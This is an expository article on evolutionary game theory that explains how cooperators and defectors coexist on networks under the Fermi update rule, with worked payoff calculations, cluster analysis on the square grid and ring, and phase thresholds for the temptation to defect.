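# How cooperators and defectors coexist on networks under the Fermi update rule

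## What are the game and the Fermi rule, and what do they produce without a network?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games with one another and in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. The biologist John Maynard Smith laid its foundations in the 1970s by borrowing game theory from economics and treating a player's payoff as reproductive success. Social scientists later applied the same mathematics to habits and customs, which spread when people copy whoever does well. Much of the field concerns cooperation, which is behaviour that benefits somebody else but leaves the individual worse off. Cooperation persists even though natural selection should eliminate it.

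In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid, let each play only with those nearby, and found that cooperation could last indefinitely. Physicists took up the idea because a grid of players who influence their neighbours resembles a grid of interacting atoms. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, reviews the large literature that followed.

In one family of models, each player sits on a node of a network and plays a simple game with its neighbours. Now and then a player compares its earnings with those of one neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying follows the Fermi function, which physicists use to describe the statistics of electrons, so this is called the Fermi update rule. In many such models cooperators coexist with the defectors who exploit them, although the defectors would take over without a network, where everyone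 meets everyone.

### The games

Each player holds one of two strategies. A cooperator cooperates with everyone it meets, and a defector defects against everyone. Players don't remember earlier meetings, so the model excludes conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move.

A meeting of two players has four possible payoffs. Two cooperators each earn R, the reward. Two defectors each earn P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The names come from a story about two arrested burglars whom the police question separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by confessing.

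The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses values for which defecting against a cooperator earns T = 5 and cooperating earns R = 3, while defecting against a defector earns P = 1 and cooperating earns S = 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Many papers, including *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998), also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

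Most network studies reduce the four payoffs to a single parameter because four are awkward to explore by simulation. Following Nowak and May, they set R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = b, where b is the temptation and is greater than 1. This game is called the weak prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. A defector paired with a cooperator is therefore an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. According to Szabó and Fáth, Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour on a grid when they set S slightly below zero, so the simplification seems harmless there.

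The donation game is another special case, common in biology. A cooperator bears a cost to give its partner a larger benefit, and a defector does neither. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out the convenient feature that the gain from defecting is exactly the cost, whether the partner cooperates or defects.

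The snowdrift game, also called hawk–dove or chicken, is a milder dilemma. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but digging alone is better than spending the night there. An open road is worth 1 to each driver. Digging alone reduces a driver's payoff by c, where 0 < c < 1, and if both dig, each loses c/2. Then R = 1 − c/2, S = 1 − c, T = 1 and P = 0, so T > R > S > P, which is the prisoner's dilemma ranking with the last two payoffs swapped. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but the best reply to a defector is now to cooperate.

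| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Roca and colleagues' numbers) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donation game | benefit | benefit − cost | 0 | −cost |
| Snowdrift game | 1 | 1 − c/2 | 0 | 1 − c |

### Neighbours and accumulated payoff

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Each node holds one player. A player's neighbours are the players it is linked to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. On a square grid where players meet only those directly above, below, left and right, every player has degree 4. In the standard models, players play with and learn from the same neighbours, but some researchers use one network for playing and another for learning.

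A player's accumulated payoff, U, is the sum of what it earns against all its neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, defecting neighbours contribute nothing, so a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nb. At b = 1.2, for example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, while a defector with only one earns 1.2.

A player's payoff can be the sum over its games or that sum divided by the player's degree. If every player has the same degree, this choice changes only the scale of the payoffs, but it matters a great deal where degrees differ. Models also differ in whether a player plays against itself, as in Szabó and Tőke's original model. Self-play helps cooperators, because a cooperator earns 1 from itself and a defector earns nothing. On the square grid, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators then earns 5, while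 a defector in the same position earns 4b. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki's *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* leaves out self-play.

### The copying rule, step by step

The population changes through many small events, one player at a time:

1. Draw a player x at random from the whole network.
2. Draw a player y at random from among x's neighbours.
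3. Add up the payoffs U_x and U_y that the two earn against their own neighbours.
4. Let x take over y's strategy with probability W = 1/(1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K]). Otherwise x stays as it is.

Player y does not change strategy in this update. If x and y have the same strategy, nothing happens, so strategies change only along links between a cooperator and a defector. The positive number K is the noise.

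Suppose b = 1.2 on the square grid. Player x is a defector with one cooperating neighbour, y, and earns 1.2. Player y has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, which is 0.8 more than x. The table shows the chance that x copies y when x revises and looks at y, and the chance that y copies x when the roles are reversed.

| K | Defector copies the richer cooperator | Cooperator copies the poorer defector |
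|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| 8 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The two chances always add up to 1, because the formula depends only on the payoff difference and reversing its sign turns W into 1 − W. In the limit as K goes to 0, x always copies a neighbour who earns more and never copies one who earns less. The only randomness left is in the choice of x and y and in ties, where W is one half at any K. As K grows without limit, W approaches one half whatever the payoffs.

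K has the same units as the payoffs. It is roughly the payoff difference below which players often keep or adopt the strategy that earned less, so K = 0.4 is a lot of noise when payoffs differ by 0.1 and very little when they differ by 10. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect if x and y play equally many games, because the constant cancels in the difference. If one has ten links and the other two, the constant does not cancel, and adding it changes the probability that one copies the other.

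Szabó and Tőke introduced K to allow for irrational choices, but noise does not require irrationality. Szabó and Fáth cite work in which players judge payoffs that fluctuate at random, which has the same effect as a higher K.

Many biology papers write the formula with β = 1/K and call β the intensity of selection. When β is small, W is close to 1/2 + β(U_y − U_x)/4, which is linear in the payoff difference. This regime is called weak selection, and many of the subject's exact results apply to it.

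### Where the rule came from

The curve reached game theory through economics. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) studies players on a lattice who each interact directly with only a few others and revise their choices with an element of chance. It also compares this local contact with contact across a whole population. Blume's players follow what economists call the logit rule. Instead of copying a neighbour, a player works out what it would earn from each of its own options, given what its neighbours are doing, and picks the better one with a probability that follows the same S-shaped curve. Later papers cite Blume for the function, but his paper does not contain the copying rule.

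Szabó and Tőke introduced the rule in its present form. They had in mind an earlier random version of the Nowak–May model, by Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May, in which a player considers its whole neighbourhood. Szabó and Tőke's rule requires less intelligence of players because each compares itself with a single neighbour. They also chose it because it suited an approximation method they wanted to use.

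Biologists' standard model of selection in a finite population was the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces another. Fitness has to be positive, which restricts the payoffs, and selection can only become so strong. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, replaced the Moran process with a comparison of two random individuals through the Fermi function. This "pairwise comparison" works with any payoffs and ranges from pure chance at β = 0 to strict imitation of the better-off individual as β grows. In their 2007 paper, they credit Blume as well as Szabó and Tőke.

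Researchers still distinguish copying others from reasoning about one's own options. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) classes the Fermi rule as "extrinsic" because a player looks at what others earn without considering whether the same strategy would work equally well for itself. This matters little when all players are in the same position, but a player who copies a much better connected neighbour may earn less than that neighbour does.

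### Everyone meets everyone

Without a network, the population is well mixed, meaning that every player is equally likely to meet, and to copy, every other. According to Szabó and Fáth, a very large population is effectively well mixed if all players are linked to each other, or if each plays with a few partners who change at random at every step.

Let ρ be the share of cooperators and let each player play z games. On average a cooperator and a defector then earn

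U_C = z[ρR + (1 − ρ)S] and U_D = z[ρT + (1 − ρ)P].

The share ρ rises when a defector copies a cooperator. For that, x must be a defector, which has probability 1 − ρ, y must be a cooperator, which has probability ρ, and the copying must succeed. So gains come at the rate

ρ(1 − ρ) × 1/(1 + exp[(U_D − U_C)/K]).

Losses need x to be a cooperator and y a defector, which is just as likely, and come at the rate

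ρ(1 − ρ) × 1/(1 + exp[(U_C − U_D)/K]).

Write a for (U_D − U_C)/K. The difference between the two fractions is 1/(1 + e^a) − 1/(1 + e^−a). Multiplying the first fraction above and below by e^(−a/2), and the second by e^(a/2), gives both the same denominator, and what remains is (e^(−a/2) − e^(a/2))/(e^(a/2) + e^(−a/2)). That is −tanh(a/2), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a smooth curve that climbs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero. Hence

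dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K],

with time in units in which each player gets one chance to revise on average.

The rest points, where ρ stops changing, are ρ = 0, ρ = 1, and any ρ at which U_D = U_C. None of these conditions involves K. K only scales the argument of tanh and can never change its sign, so it affects how fast the population moves but not where it goes.

In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff gap is U_D − U_C = z[ρ(T − R) + (1 − ρ)(P − S)]. Since T − R and P − S are both positive, defectors earn more at every mixture, and ρ falls to zero unless everyone starts as a cooperator. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki give the same equation and also conclude that cooperators die out at every K.

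The donation game shows how K affects the speed at which cooperators disappear. Suppose each player plays four games and cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per game. A defector is then always ahead by 0.4, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at the rate tanh(0.2/K). Cooperators fall from half the population to one per cent in about 4.8 time units at K = 0.1, 9.9 at K = 0.4 and 92 at K = 4. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the last cooperators disappear more slowly. Defectors there earn payoffs only from cooperators, so their advantage, z(b − 1)ρ, shrinks as cooperators become rarer. As a result, ρ still goes to zero, but eventually only in proportion to 1/t.

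In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators still decline when payoffs vary by chance. The equation puts average payoffs into tanh, but a player with four random partners can earn more or less than the average. Suppose a defector has met n cooperators and a cooperator has met m. The reverse draw, m for the defector and n for the cooperator, is equally likely, and the defector's total payoff over the two cases is higher than the cooperator's. Since tanh is always increasing and treats gains and losses alike, the two cases together lower ρ.

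The replicator equation, the standard equation in the field, gives the same result. For large K, tanh is close to its argument, so the Fermi equation becomes dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(U_C − U_D)/2K. Apart from the constant, this is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Traulsen and colleagues made this connection in their 2006 paper. The two equations have the same rest points, and ρ moves in the same direction under both everywhere else.

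The extinction of cooperators does depend on copying. Under the logit rule, where players choose among all their options, the cooperator fraction in the same donation game settles at ρ = 1/(1 + exp(0.4/K)), which is 2 per cent at K = 0.1, 27 per cent at K = 0.4 and nearly half at K = 4. These players keep choosing cooperation by mistake, and do so more often as noise increases. Players who can only copy may also copy someone who earns less, but these mistakes occur in both directions, so the bias towards defection remains. Once the last cooperator has gone, nobody can copy cooperation again.

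### A mixture that the game makes by itself

In the snowdrift game the same equation behaves differently. With the payoffs above,

U_C − U_D = z[(1 − c) − ρ(1 − c/2)].

When cooperators are scarce this is positive. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 − c per game while they earn nothing from one another, and ρ rises. When nearly everyone cooperates the sign flips, because a defector then earns 1 per game and a cooperator only 1 − c/2. In between lies a share at which the two do equally well,

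ρ* = (1 − c)/(1 − c/2).

At c = 0.5 the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0.75, S = 0.5 and P = 0, so the equilibrium share of cooperators is ρ* = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. A cooperator then earns 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 2/3 per game, and a defector earns the same, 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The share of cooperators falls as digging takes more effort, from 95 per cent at c = 0.1 to 18 per cent at c = 0.9.

The mixture is stable because defectors earn more when the fraction of cooperators is above ρ* and cooperators earn more when it is below. Any starting point with both strategies present leads there, and K again affects only the speed. If each player has few partners, chance can shift the equilibrium slightly, but this effect fades as the number of games grows. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy, though this can take an extremely long time. Players in the mixture earn less than they would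 if everyone cooperated. At c = 0.5, everyone in the mixture earns an average of 2/3 per game, compared with 3/4 in a population of cooperators.

The general formula for the balance point is ρ* = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). In the snowdrift game, S exceeds P and T exceeds R, so ρ* lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, S is below P, so the numerator is negative. The formula then gives a negative share of cooperators if the denominator is positive and a share above 1 if it is negative, and neither is possible in a real population. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, S = P and the balance point is exactly zero. The payoffs therefore produce coexistence in a well-mixed snowdrift game but not in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, and the Fermi rule does not produce it there at any level of noise. If cooperators and defectors coexist in a prisoner's dilemma under this rule, the reason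 must be who meets whom.

### Two kinds of player, or one kind that tosses a coin

Game theory also uses "mixed" to describe a strategy in which a single player chooses at random, as good poker players do when they decide whether to bluff. In the snowdrift game with c = 0.5, cooperating with probability 2/3 is the mixed strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. As Roca and colleagues explain, Maynard Smith reinterpreted this probability as a frequency in a population, where two thirds of the individuals always cooperate and one third always defect.

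In a well-mixed population, a mix of two-thirds pure cooperators and one-third pure defectors is hard to distinguish from a population in which every player cooperates with probability 2/3, because a random opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 in either case. Only the first description fits the Fermi rule, under which each player is a pure cooperator or a pure defector at any moment. A player changes strategy only by copying another player, and chance affects whether it copies but does not randomize its moves.

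The two readings also have different consequences on a network. If every player tossed the same coin afresh in each game, every neighbourhood would look alike on average, and it would make no difference who sat next to whom. With pure cooperators and pure defectors, the arrangement can affect earnings. When half the population cooperates on a square grid, an average cooperator may have two or three cooperating neighbours, depending on how the players are placed, and so earn 2 or 3 in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The well-mixed equation contains only ρ, so it can't represent the effect of placement.

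## How do both strategies survive when every player has the same number of neighbours?

On a network, cooperators can meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. This is simplest to study on a regular graph, a network in which every player has the same number of neighbours, z. The square grid is a regular graph with z = 4.

### Gains and losses on a single link

Take one link between a cooperator and a defector, the only kind along which strategies change, and call the payoffs of its two players U_C and U_D. In a population of N players, an update draws the defector as player x with probability 1/N, and then draws the cooperator from among the defector's neighbours with probability 1/z. The defector may then copy, so this link adds a cooperator with probability

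(1/Nz) × 1/(1 + exp[(U_D − U_C)/K]).

The update is just as likely to draw the cooperator first and the defector second, so the link removes a cooperator with probability

(1/Nz) × 1/(1 + exp[(U_C − U_D)/K]).

The difference between the two fractions already came up in the well-mixed calculation. It equals tanh[(U_C − U_D)/2K]. Adding up all the links gives the expected change in the number of cooperators in one update:

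(1/Nz) × Σ tanh[(U_C − U_D)/2K],

where the sum Σ runs over every link that joins a cooperator to a defector. Since N updates make one unit of time, the expected rate of change of the share ρ has the same value.

This formula is exact for any arrangement of players on any regular graph, and for any of the games above. If the players are arranged at random and every link between a cooperator and a defector has the same two payoffs, it reduces to the well-mixed equation, because there are then Nzρ(1 − ρ) such links. The derivation uses equal degrees in only one step, where the two players on a link have the same chance, 1/z, of looking at each other.

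### What the balance requires

When both strategies persist, the number of cooperators fluctuates without a long-run trend, so the sum over links must average zero over time. Players keep switching in both directions. Cooperation tends to spread on links where the cooperator is richer, and defection on links where the defector is richer. These two tendencies cancel on average.

This differs from the mixture in the well-mixed snowdrift game, where cooperators and defectors earn the same. Here their average payoffs can be far apart, because only players on a link between the two strategies enter the sum. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 and raises the average for cooperators, but it has no defecting neighbour to copy it. Large payoff gaps also contribute little more than moderate ones, because tanh levels off. At K = 0.4, a link contributes 0.91 if the cooperator leads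 by 1.2 and 0.999 if it leads by 3. The number of links on which cooperators lead therefore matters more than the size of their lead.

A sum of zero does not guarantee coexistence. If K is very large, every term is close to zero however the strategies are arranged, and the number of cooperators drifts randomly until one strategy dies out. For both strategies to last, the sum has to become positive when cooperators are scarce and negative when they are common.

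### Why it matters who sits next to whom

Suppose half the players on a large square grid cooperate, and the temptation is b = 1.05. If they sit at random, everyone has two cooperating neighbours on average, so cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 2.1. If they are instead arranged so that the average cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, the average defector has one cooperating neighbour, because the two groups are equally large and each link between them joins one cooperator to one defector. Cooperators then earn 3 on average and defectors earn 1.05, even though the share of cooperators and the temptation are the same.

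A player can only copy a neighbour, so every new cooperator appears next to an existing cooperator and every new defector next to an existing defector. Both strategies therefore form clusters, even though players do not seek out their own kind. Clustering helps cooperators and hurts defectors. A new cooperator adds 1 to the payoff of the cooperator it copied, whereas a new defector takes b from the payoff of the defector it copied, which now has one fewer cooperator to exploit.

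### A defector among cooperators

Szabó and Fáth find that both strategies persist on the square grid when b = 1.05 and K = 0.4. At these values, a lone defector on a grid of cooperators earns 4 × 1.05 = 4.2, while each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A neighbour that compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.2/0.4)), about 0.95, so the defector is very likely to spread.

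Once the lone defector has spread, there are two defectors side by side. Each has three cooperating neighbours left and earns 3.15, while the cooperators around the pair still earn 3. The probability that one of these cooperators copies a defector it looks at has dropped to 0.59. The pair has six links to cooperators, and on each link either player can copy the other, so the next change adds a third defector 59 per cent of the time and removes one of the two 41 per cent of the time. In half of the removals, the original defector switches and its copy remains, so the defector has in effect moved one square.

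A third defector can extend the pair into a row or form a corner with it. In a row, the middle defector has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.1, well below the 3 that those neighbours earn. In a corner, the defectors do better at first. The cooperator inside the corner has two defecting neighbours and earns only 2, while each of those defectors earns 3.15, so the cooperator will almost certainly defect if it compares itself with one of them. But this completes a block of four in which every defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.1, while the cooperators around the block earn 3. A defector in the block that compares itself with one of these cooperators copies it with probability 0.90.

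### Cooperators among defectors

The reverse case is a lone cooperator surrounded by defectors. It earns nothing, while each of its neighbours earns 1.05 from it, and it switches to defection with probability 0.93 when it revises its strategy. Two adjacent cooperators earn 1 each, almost as much as the 1.05 earned by the defectors around them. In a block of four, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, nearly twice as much as any neighbouring defector. A defector that compares itself with a member of this block copies it with probability 0.91.

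The table gives the sum over links for small patches of either strategy, at b = 1.05 and K = 0.4. A positive sum means cooperators tend to increase. Dividing the sum by 4 gives the expected change in their number per unit of time.

| Patch | Defectors in a sea of cooperators | Cooperators in a sea of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| One player | −3.62 | −3.46 |
| Two side by side | −1.11 | −0.37 |
| Three in a corner | −0.91 | −0.35 |
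| Three in a row | +0.51 | +1.29 |
| Block of four | +6.47 | +6.64 |

The two columns look alike, but the same sign means that one kind of patch tends to grow and the other tends to shrink. Defectors spread best when alone. When surrounded by cooperators, very small groups of defectors tend to grow but a block of four tends to shrink, so a group that starts from one defector tends to stay small. When surrounded by defectors, very small groups of cooperators tend to shrink but a block of four tends to grow, so cooperators need a minimum group size before they can spread.

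Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, tested how large a cluster of cooperators must be to survive in a related game, the public goods game. Players pay into common pots, which grow by a fixed factor before the members of each group share them equally. The researchers placed a single cluster of cooperators among defectors on the square grid, used the Fermi rule with very little noise, and ran 1,000 simulations for each cluster size. Clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. Larger ones sometimes survived, and whenever they did, cooperators ended up at about 54 per cent of the population, nearly the same share as when half the players start as cooperators and are placed at random. The small patches in the table show the same threshold, although the payoffs are different.

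### Why cooperators do not take everything

The shape of the border between the two strategies matters more as the border gets longer. Suppose a straight front divides the grid, with cooperators below and defectors above. A cooperator on the front earns 3, and a defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.05. The defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.99, so cooperators seem likely to spread across the grid.

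The first defector to switch makes the straight front uneven. As a cooperator, it has one cooperating neighbour, the one behind it, and earns 1, while the defectors to its left and right each have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.1. The switch raises the number of links between the strategies in this stretch of the front from three to five, and their contribution to the sum falls from +2.95 to −0.20. If a second defector next to the new cooperator also switches, the two earn 2 each and the front can keep advancing. If the new cooperator compares its payoff with that of a defector beside it before then, it will probably go back to defecting.

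A front can also move backwards. If two players just ahead of it become cooperators and leave one defector between them, that defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.15, more than the cooperators on the old front line. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó, Antal and colleagues identified this defector as the weak point of a cooperating region. In their model, players copy a neighbour only if it earns more. A straight front is the best case for cooperators, but sooner or later it develops such a gap, which lets defectors take over a whole layer of cooperators. Without noise, this eventually wipes out cooperation on the square grid. At K = 0.4 and b = 1.05, noise lets cooperators make up for these losses.

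Flores and colleagues observed both movements at once on a square grid where each player's neighbours include the diagonal ones. A cluster of cooperators grew outwards while lines of defectors spread into it. The two changes occurred at similar rates, so the clusters kept changing shape while the overall share of cooperators held steady. With a slightly better return on contributions, defectors could no longer get in and died out.

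### Why a ring is different

On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, cooperators lose however tightly they cluster. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1, because it has only one other neighbour. The defector earns at least b from that cooperator, and b is above 1. So on every link between a cooperator and a defector, the defector earns more, whatever the arrangement, and every term in the sum is negative.

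The same argument covers every prisoner's dilemma. The cooperator earns at most R + S, and the defector earns at least T + P. Since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, the defector always earns more.

A cluster's size does not protect it. In an unbroken block of 100 cooperators on a ring, the 98 in the interior earn 2, more than the defectors at either end of the block, but they have no defecting neighbours who could copy them. At b = 1.05 and K = 0.4, the cooperators at the ends earn 1 and the defectors next to them earn 1.05. An end cooperator that compares itself with the neighbouring defector copies it with probability 0.53, while a defector that compares itself with the end cooperator copies it with probability 0.47. The block therefore loses about 0.06 members per unit of time on average and takes around 1,600 units to disappear. More noise slows the decline but cannot reverse it.

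On the ring, defectors still earn more than neighbouring cooperators as they spread. A lone defector's payoff falls from 2b to b once one of its neighbours defects, but b still exceeds the 1 that the neighbouring cooperator earns. With z neighbours, a cooperator next to a defector can earn up to z − 1, while a defector next to a cooperator can earn as little as b. On the square grid with b = 1.05, these payoffs are 3 and 1.05, so cooperators can earn more than neighbouring defectors.

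The obstacle to coexistence is the number of neighbours, not the ring itself. Szabó and Fáth describe preliminary simulations of a ring where each player plays with four neighbours, the nearest two on each side. Both strategies persist over a range of b when noise is low, but when noise is higher, one takes over, and which one depends on b.

### Colonies and gangs

Simulations of thousands of players show these local tendencies. Szabó and Tőke looked at both ends of the range in which the strategies coexist. Where cooperators are nearly extinct, the survivors live in scattered colonies surrounded by defectors. The colonies drift and change in size and shape. Some vanish, some split, and two that meet can merge, which improves their chances of survival.

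Where defectors are rare, they form what Szabó and Tőke call "gangs", which move among the cooperators. In their model, players also play against themselves. At b = 1.222, a lone defector earns 4.89 and its neighbours earn 4, so one of them soon copies it. The two defectors then earn 3.67 each, less than the cooperators beside them, so one of the pair soon switches back. As this repeats, the defector moves around the grid at random. Gangs that collide can merge, and because players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, a gang can also split or die out.

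Nowak and May's original model shows a deterministic version of the same process. Each player has eight neighbours, and all players update at once by copying the highest earner nearby. Szabó and Fáth report that when b is slightly above 1, a lone defector becomes a block of nine in one step and shrinks back to a single defector in the next. At b = 1.05, the lone defector earns 8.4, so its neighbours copy it. The block's highest-earning defectors then earn only 5.25, while cooperators at its edge earn up to 7, so the outer defectors switch back to cooperation.

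*Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2012) reports the sizes of cooperator clusters on a 100 × 100 grid at K = 0.83, where players copy one neighbour at a time. A snapshot from well inside the range of coexistence has 77 clusters, from single players up to one of 3,042, with a weighted average size of about 1,925. A second snapshot, taken close to the point where cooperators die out, has 99 clusters, the largest with 162 members, and a weighted average size of 70. Cooperation therefore disappears by breaking up into pieces, and the smaller the pieces, the larger the share of their members who face defectors. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), which studies players who always copy their best-earning neighbour, notes that only a thick enough cluster has interior members with four cooperating neighbours, who are shielded from defectors.

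Clusters also explain why cooperation often falls before it rises. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* starts with cooperators placed at random on half of a 40 × 40 grid. Defectors gain early on, leaving only a few small islands of cooperators. These islands then expand until cooperators are the majority, though regions of defectors remain. The simulation uses a different update rule, but the same sequence makes sense under the Fermi rule, because cooperators placed at random have none of the benefits of clustering, and those who survive the early losses are mostly those who happened to have cooperating neighbours. Szabó and Fáth find that when randomly chosen players update one at a time, the eventual mixture does not depend on the starting arrangement.

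### Equal degrees are enough

Every player on the square grid has four neighbours, so none succeeds by playing more games than others. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, describe how a cooperator with many neighbours gains from the cooperators that gather around it, while a defector with many neighbours sees its payoff fall as they turn to defection. Unequal degrees can amplify these two feedbacks, but both also occur in the worked example, where all degrees are equal.

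Coexistence does not require a grid either. Szabó and Fáth report similar behaviour on the random regular graph, which has no geometry but gives every player the same number of fixed neighbours. Players do need to keep their neighbours for some time, however. Flores and colleagues ran their public goods game with the same group sizes but drew new partners for each player from the whole population at every step. Cooperators could no longer build clusters, and the population always ended in full cooperation or full defection, depending on the return on contributions.

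Having too many neighbours has a similar effect. Szabó and Fáth describe work by Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco on rings in which each player is linked to its z nearest neighbours. Players copy only neighbours who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Cooperators survived when z was between 4 and about 64, and the range of b over which the strategies coexisted narrowed as z increased. With enough neighbours, each player's neighbourhood resembles the whole population, and defectors win as they do when everyone meets everyone.

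## Where does coexistence begin and end as defection becomes more tempting?

On a large square grid with the noise K held fixed, defectors die out once the population settles if the temptation b is below a lower threshold, b_c1. Above b_c1, some defectors survive, and their share grows with b. Above an upper threshold, b_c2, cooperators die out. Physicists call these three ranges the all-C, mixed (C+D) and all-D phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam.

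All-cooperation and all-defection are absorbing states at every b, because players can only copy a strategy that a neighbour holds. The phases differ in whether a small group playing the other strategy can persist. In the all-C phase, any small group of defectors eventually disappears, as does any small group of cooperators in the all-D phase. In the mixed phase, either strategy can invade the other, and invaders that survive the first few steps establish a lasting population.

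### Szabó and Tőke's thresholds

Szabó and Tőke simulated grids with 200 to 1,000 players on a side, joining opposite edges so that no player sat on a border. Each run began with a random arrangement, and players played against themselves as well as their four neighbours. At K = 0.1, cooperators made up about half the population at b = 1.4 and died out at b = 1.8472. At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexisted from b = 1.2687 to b = 1.6644. Below that range, at b = 1.2, everyone ended up cooperating, although a defector earned 20 per cent more than a cooperator from each cooperating neighbour.

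These thresholds are high because of self-play. If a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and each has n cooperating neighbours, they earn n and nb without self-play, so the defector earns more whenever b is above 1. With self-play the cooperator earns n + 1, so the defector earns more only when b is above (n + 1)/n, which is 2 for n = 1, 3/2 for n = 2 and 4/3 for n = 3. At b = 1.2 and n = 2, the defector earns 2.4, while the cooperator earns 2 without self-play and 3 with it.

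In simulations at low noise, Szabó and Tőke found that as b rises, the share of cooperators falls in steps at values such as b = 4/3 and b = 3/2. When b passes 3/2, every link between a cooperator and a defector who each have two cooperating neighbours switches from favouring the cooperator to favouring the defector. Less noise makes the switch more abrupt.

When Szabó and Tőke let players also interact with their diagonal neighbours, coexistence began and ended at lower values of the temptation to defect. The upper threshold was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried. Self-play is then one game in nine instead of one in five, so the bonus cooperators get from playing themselves counts for less.

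Without self-play, cooperators and defectors coexist on the square grid over a much narrower range of b. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, report that across all noise levels K, the lower threshold falls as low as b = 0.940 and the upper threshold rises as high as b = 1.078. The range at any single K is smaller because both thresholds change with K.

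The coexistence range includes values of b below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and cooperators would take over a well-mixed population. On the grid at b = 0.95, a lone defector still earns 3.8, while its cooperating neighbours earn 3 each. Defectors therefore survive on the grid just below b = 1, and cooperators survive just above it.

The range is also narrow in the donation game. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, simulated it on the square grid at K = 0.1, without self-play and with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1. Cooperators vanished when the cost reached 0.02112 of the net benefit (the benefit minus the cost), so cooperation survived only if the benefit was more than about 48 times the cost.

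### What makes a phase mixed

In the mixed phase, players never stop switching strategies. On a link between a cooperator and a defector (a C–D link), the probability that the cooperator copies the defector and the probability that the defector copies the cooperator add up to 1. Each C–D link therefore causes 1/z switches per unit of time on average, whatever the payoffs and the noise. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 players has two million links. If a quarter of them are C–D links, 125,000 players switch in each unit of time, and the average player switches once every eight units. Payoffs affect only the direction of the switches. A population with a single strategy has no C–D links, so no one switches.

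Under the Fermi rule, the final share of cooperators does not depend on the starting mixture. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the random movement of gangs of defectors, which erases the initial arrangement. In Nowak and May's deterministic model, isolated gangs stay where they are when b is between 1 and 4/3, so the number of gangs at the end depends on the number at the start. Under the Fermi rule, gangs disappear faster than they split when b is low enough, so full cooperation can emerge at b above 1.

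Without this randomness, the starting mixture can decide the outcome. In Yang, Rong and Wang's *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2015), players on a square grid copied whichever neighbour earned the most, unless they earned more themselves. For b between 1 and 4/3, a connected cluster of cooperators spanned the grid only if cooperators made up more than about 75.5 per cent of the population at the start. For b between 3/2 and 2, the threshold was 95.5 per cent. Cooperators and defectors can also coexist in this model, but their final shares depend on the initial conditions.

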